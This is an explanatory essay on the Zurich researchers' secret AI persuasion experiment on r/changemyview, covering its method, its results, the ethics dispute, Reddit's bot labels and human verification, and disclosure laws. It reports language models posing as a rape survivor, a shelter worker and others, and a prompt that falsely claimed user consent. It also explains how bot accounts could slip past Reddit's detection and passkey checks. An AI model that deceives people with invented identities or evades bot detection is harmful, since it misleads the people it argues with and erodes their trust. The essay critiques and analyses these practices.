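A website can require operators to say which accounts are agents even if it doesn't ask anyone for a personhood credential. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly broke such a rule on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. They used language models to write comments in live debates, and the people who replied did not know that a machine had written them.

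### How the experiment worked

A member of r/changemyview posts an opinion she accepts may be flawed, and others argue against it. If a reply changes her view, she awards its author a point called a delta. The forum doesn't allow undisclosed bots or AI-generated comments.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three methods:

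- Generic: the models saw only the post.
- Personalised: another model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed her gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- Community-aligned: a version of GPT-4o, trained on comments that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

For each post, the software generated 16 replies and a language model chose the best in a knockout contest. An account then posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers said they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

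The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had been shadow-banned, which hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 together posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets about 7,000.

Some accounts posted invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which they posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal, professional or social identity. A language model labelled the comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its identity labels and found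 no systematic errors.

### What the deltas measured

The draft reports how often each kind of comment earned a delta:

| Author of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparison among the three AI methods is fairly reliable because the researchers assigned them at random, and it suggests that profiling people made little difference. The comparison with people is weaker because the researchers did not randomly decide which posts would get a human reply. The human figure also covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16. In the draft, the researchers partly address this objection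 by comparing the AI with individual members, and the personalised comments did better than 98% of experienced members who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that later disappeared, leaving 478. If members who enjoyed a debate were less likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the AI's success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 AI comments, and a report in the AI Incident Database quotes the researchers as claiming 137 deltas. These totals suggest a lower success rate of 7.7%. That is still well above the human rate, but the researchers do not say in the draft whether the human rate also leaves out deleted posts.

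Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy, and nobody checked whether the people who gave one still held their new opinion a week later. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, point out that some participating members may have been bots too. Because many of the AI's comments included invented experiences, the results do not show how persuasive it would have been if it had argued honestly.

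### The complaint and the responses

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. After more than a month of exchanges, the moderators informed the forum on 26 April. They also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, arguing that a published study would encourage others to experiment on communities without consent.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They also said that people who know they are in an experiment do not behave as they would with a real manipulator. That is a fair point about method, but it doesn't explain why the experiment needed accounts that posed as rape survivors. OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum, but it used a downloaded copy and recruited people to judge the arguments.

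The university first gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish. They also stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

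Accounts differ on how far the university had approved the plan. The researchers said its ethics committee had approved their approach. According to Alpert and Adams, the researchers had approval for arguments based on values but never sought it for personalised ones. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

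In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers can sometimes study people without prior consent, but only if there is no other way to answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and participants can withdraw their data afterwards. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. The moderators said they would have refused.

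### What members lost

Some of the AI's comments contained no false claims. One reader of Retraction Watch argued that the source of a comment doesn't matter because its effect comes from the words, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym. This is a reasonable defence of comments that make a purely logical argument. If paying physics teachers more would cause resentment among English teachers, it would do so no matter who pointed it out.

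But members also share experiences, which count as evidence only if someone had them. A shelter worker who posts under a pseudonym can still teach readers something about the shelter. If a language model invented the shelter, readers learn nothing about shelters from the account, even if its conclusion happens to be correct.

Members also lost something when the AI invented nothing. Someone who spends half an hour answering an objection usually hopes to change the other person's mind, but there was no person behind the AI's objections. One research team also posted the replies under many names, so a member who met the same argument from two accounts might have thought that two people had reached it independently. Alpert and Adams add that people can ask a human speaker what she wants and decide whether to trust her. Members could not take into account that the researchers were testing persuasion.

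The experiment also damaged trust in comments by real people. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, had joined because he found the forum "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". Members who suspect that a real survivor is a bot may dismiss true testimony. The experiment did not measure this loss of trust, which could last longer than any change of opinion about teachers' pay.

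### Reddit's labels and human checks

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an "[App]" label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the labels were due to appear on profiles from 31 March, and developers can register their accounts to get the label. Social Media Today traces the policy partly to anger over the Zurich experiment.

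Reddit also asks some suspicious accounts to prove that a person is behind them, though these checks are supposed to be rare. TechSpot names unusually rapid posting and technical anomalies as triggers. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit relies on passkeys and Face ID for now and may restrict accounts that fail. A passkey is a login secret stored on a device, which the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying the aim is to confirm that there is a person, "not who that person is". Reddit may still ask for government identification where local law demands it.

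These measures might not have stopped the Zurich researchers. Their 13 surviving accounts each posted about once a day, after a random delay, so their posting speed would not have stood out. If Reddit had asked for proof that a person was present, a researcher could have unlocked a phone and then let the model continue writing. A passkey also lets one person verify many accounts, unlike a personhood credential.

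The label is more useful to honest operators, because it gives them a standard way to disclose an agent across Reddit. Otherwise, communities rely on their own rules, which vary. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that rules about AI were more common in large communities and in those about art or celebrities than in social support communities, where an agent posing as a survivor could do particular harm.

### How disclosure affects cooperation and persuasion

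Disclosure can have a cost even when the machine behaves well. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Nearly 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some with another person and some with a bot that ran a learning algorithm rather than a language model. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite. This produced four groups:

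| | Told the partner was a person | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a person | True | False |
| Partner was a bot | False | True |

Participants cooperated more with bots they took for people than with real people. This advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot. They did not overcome their bias against bots during the game, even though the bot was cooperative.

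Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues found a similar reaction to a language model in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025). In their experiment, 3,552 people played two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes made a player's decisions. Participants were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure whether it was. People also handed more of their own decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would not be told.

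Labels seem to matter less for written arguments. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages changed support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on that change. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that people may find an argument they would have ignored from a person more credible when it comes from an AI.

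These results are compatible because a player in a prisoner's dilemma has to guess what her partner will do, so her beliefs about that partner matter a great deal, while a reader can judge an argument partly on its content. If this explains the difference, a label on marlow_7 would probably affect the trust that the woman on the solar forum places in its discount offer more than her belief in its explanation of the fan. But the message experiment involved no long conversations or invented life stories, so its result may not apply to r/changemyview.

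There is less evidence from public sites. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an openly declared AI account that checked facts in YouTube videos and posted comments. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or because the account said it was an AI. Comments without links, posted less often, did better. The researchers thought the disclosure had put some users off, and one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The study had no undisclosed account for comparison, so the effect of disclosure is unknown.

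### What the EU and California require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. People must be told clearly and no later than the first interaction. Providers need not tell them if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems used to fight crime are exempt.

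Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. The amendments of July 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, but did not delay the duty to inform people.

Under a separate rule, organisations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose when AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Zurich researchers said they had reviewed every comment, but they hid their responsibility for the comments, so they would have struggled to rely on that exception. Their experiment ended before Article 50 applied, and they might also have argued that the Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research.

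Article 50 is less clear about agents whose operators can rewrite their instructions. The developers of a program like OpenClaw could make it announce that it is an AI, but a user could delete that instruction and tell the agent to pose as an electrician. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover Article 50's duty to disclose. If an advertising agency offered marlow_7 under its own name, the agency might count as the provider. A hobbyist who uses someone else's program for private purposes probably would not.

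California's bot law, in force since July 2019, places the duty to disclose on whoever uses the bot. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user's purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

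The California law would therefore not have covered most of the Zurich comments. An argument about teachers' pay is not meant to sell anything or, unless it concerns a ballot, to influence an election. The law also might not cover a sales bot that pretends to be human but says nothing false about the product. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user could mistake it for a person, but that law covers chatbots designed for social relationships.

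Neither Article 50 nor California's bot law requires an agent to identify itself to another agent. If marlow_7 dealt only with a homeowner's shopping agent, marlow_7's provider could argue that the system was not interacting directly with a person. The machine-readable marks might help the shopping agent recognise AI-written text, but they would not show who was behind it, and rewriting the text can easily remove them.

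### Identifying an agent on request

Stanford scholars proposed a broader rule in *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (Stanford HAI, 2021). An autonomous AI would have to identify itself whenever any person or agent asked, using a cryptographic token that shows it is artificial and identifies the product. If the system can learn, the token would also contain a fingerprint of its ownership and training history.

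| | EU, Article 50 | California's bot law | Stanford proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider | Whoever uses the bot | The autonomous AI |
| Who is informed | People | People in California | Any person or agent that asks |
| When | By the first interaction | When using a bot to deceive someone about a sale or vote | On request |
| Is anything owed to another agent? | No | No | Yes |

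The scholars were responding to Google Duplex, a phone assistant that said "um" and, in tests by the New York Times in 2019, denied being a robot. Someone who suspected Duplex could have asked for its token. On r/changemyview, however, no user ever raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, according to the draft, so a rule that depends on someone asking would not have helped them. Utah's similar but narrower rule requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks.

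Because the Stanford rule lets programs ask too, a forum's software could ask every account at registration whether it is artificial, without anyone having to suspect it first. A token can prove that an account is artificial, but an account that provides none could belong to a person or to an operator who is breaking the rule. The scholars also worry that people might pretend to be bots to escape blame, and they leave open how to treat a human agent who supervises several chatbots or uses AI to turn a few words into prose.

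### Whether a duty helps when dishonest operators ignore it

One objection to a duty to disclose is that only honest operators will comply. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them agents, and operators label 80 of the agents. Agents then make up 20 of the 920 unlabelled accounts, or about 2%, down from 10%. Readers can be more confident that an unlabelled account is a person. But the operators of those 20 agents chose to hide them, and may find it easier to deceive readers who now assume that every agent has a label.

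Forums can't reliably detect AI accounts that don't disclose themselves. Reddit missed 13 of the 34 Zurich accounts, and it may have hidden the other 21 because they behaved like spam rather than because anyone recognised AI writing. Stricter detection would also catch more people by mistake. Curl's experience with security reports showed that asking for disclosure and then punishing those who give it teaches people to lie, so a forum that wants honest labels has to let labelled agents do something useful.

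Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules aren't enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems establish credibility. They found that the Zurich comments cited outside sources and contradicted people far more than human comments in earlier studies. Labeling the comments as AI-written would not change this, but it would have made some of their other findings much less worrying, because an account marked as an AI can't gain much by writing "as a Black man" or claiming to work at a shelter. Audits would be a useful addition, though like disclosure rules, they would miss agents whose operators hide them.

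Labels can also make people reject good advice. Suppose an agent diagnoses faulty inverters correctly 90% of the time and the average forum member 70%. If a label leads 20 owners to follow a member instead, about four more of them will replace the wrong part. An operator can respond by publishing the agent's success rate alongside the label. Owners could then choose for themselves, which they can't do if the operator hides that the agent is a machine. Hiding it would also let an agent that is right only 40% of the time be trusted as much as a member.

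A rule can be worth having even if nobody can enforce it immediately. Most breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. A company that hides its agents risks having an employee, a customer or a leaked file expose them years later, and it has to explain to its lawyers and business partners why it is taking that risk.

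The Zurich case shows how this can work without a new law. The forum's members never caught the researchers, who revealed the experiment themselves. But the forum already had a rule, so the moderators could show that the researchers had broken it, and the university had advised the researchers in writing to follow it. Although the researchers' names stayed secret, the university knew who the principal investigator was and could issue a warning. MJ Rathbun's operator had no known employer to complain to, and a legal duty would not have changed that until somebody identified the operator.
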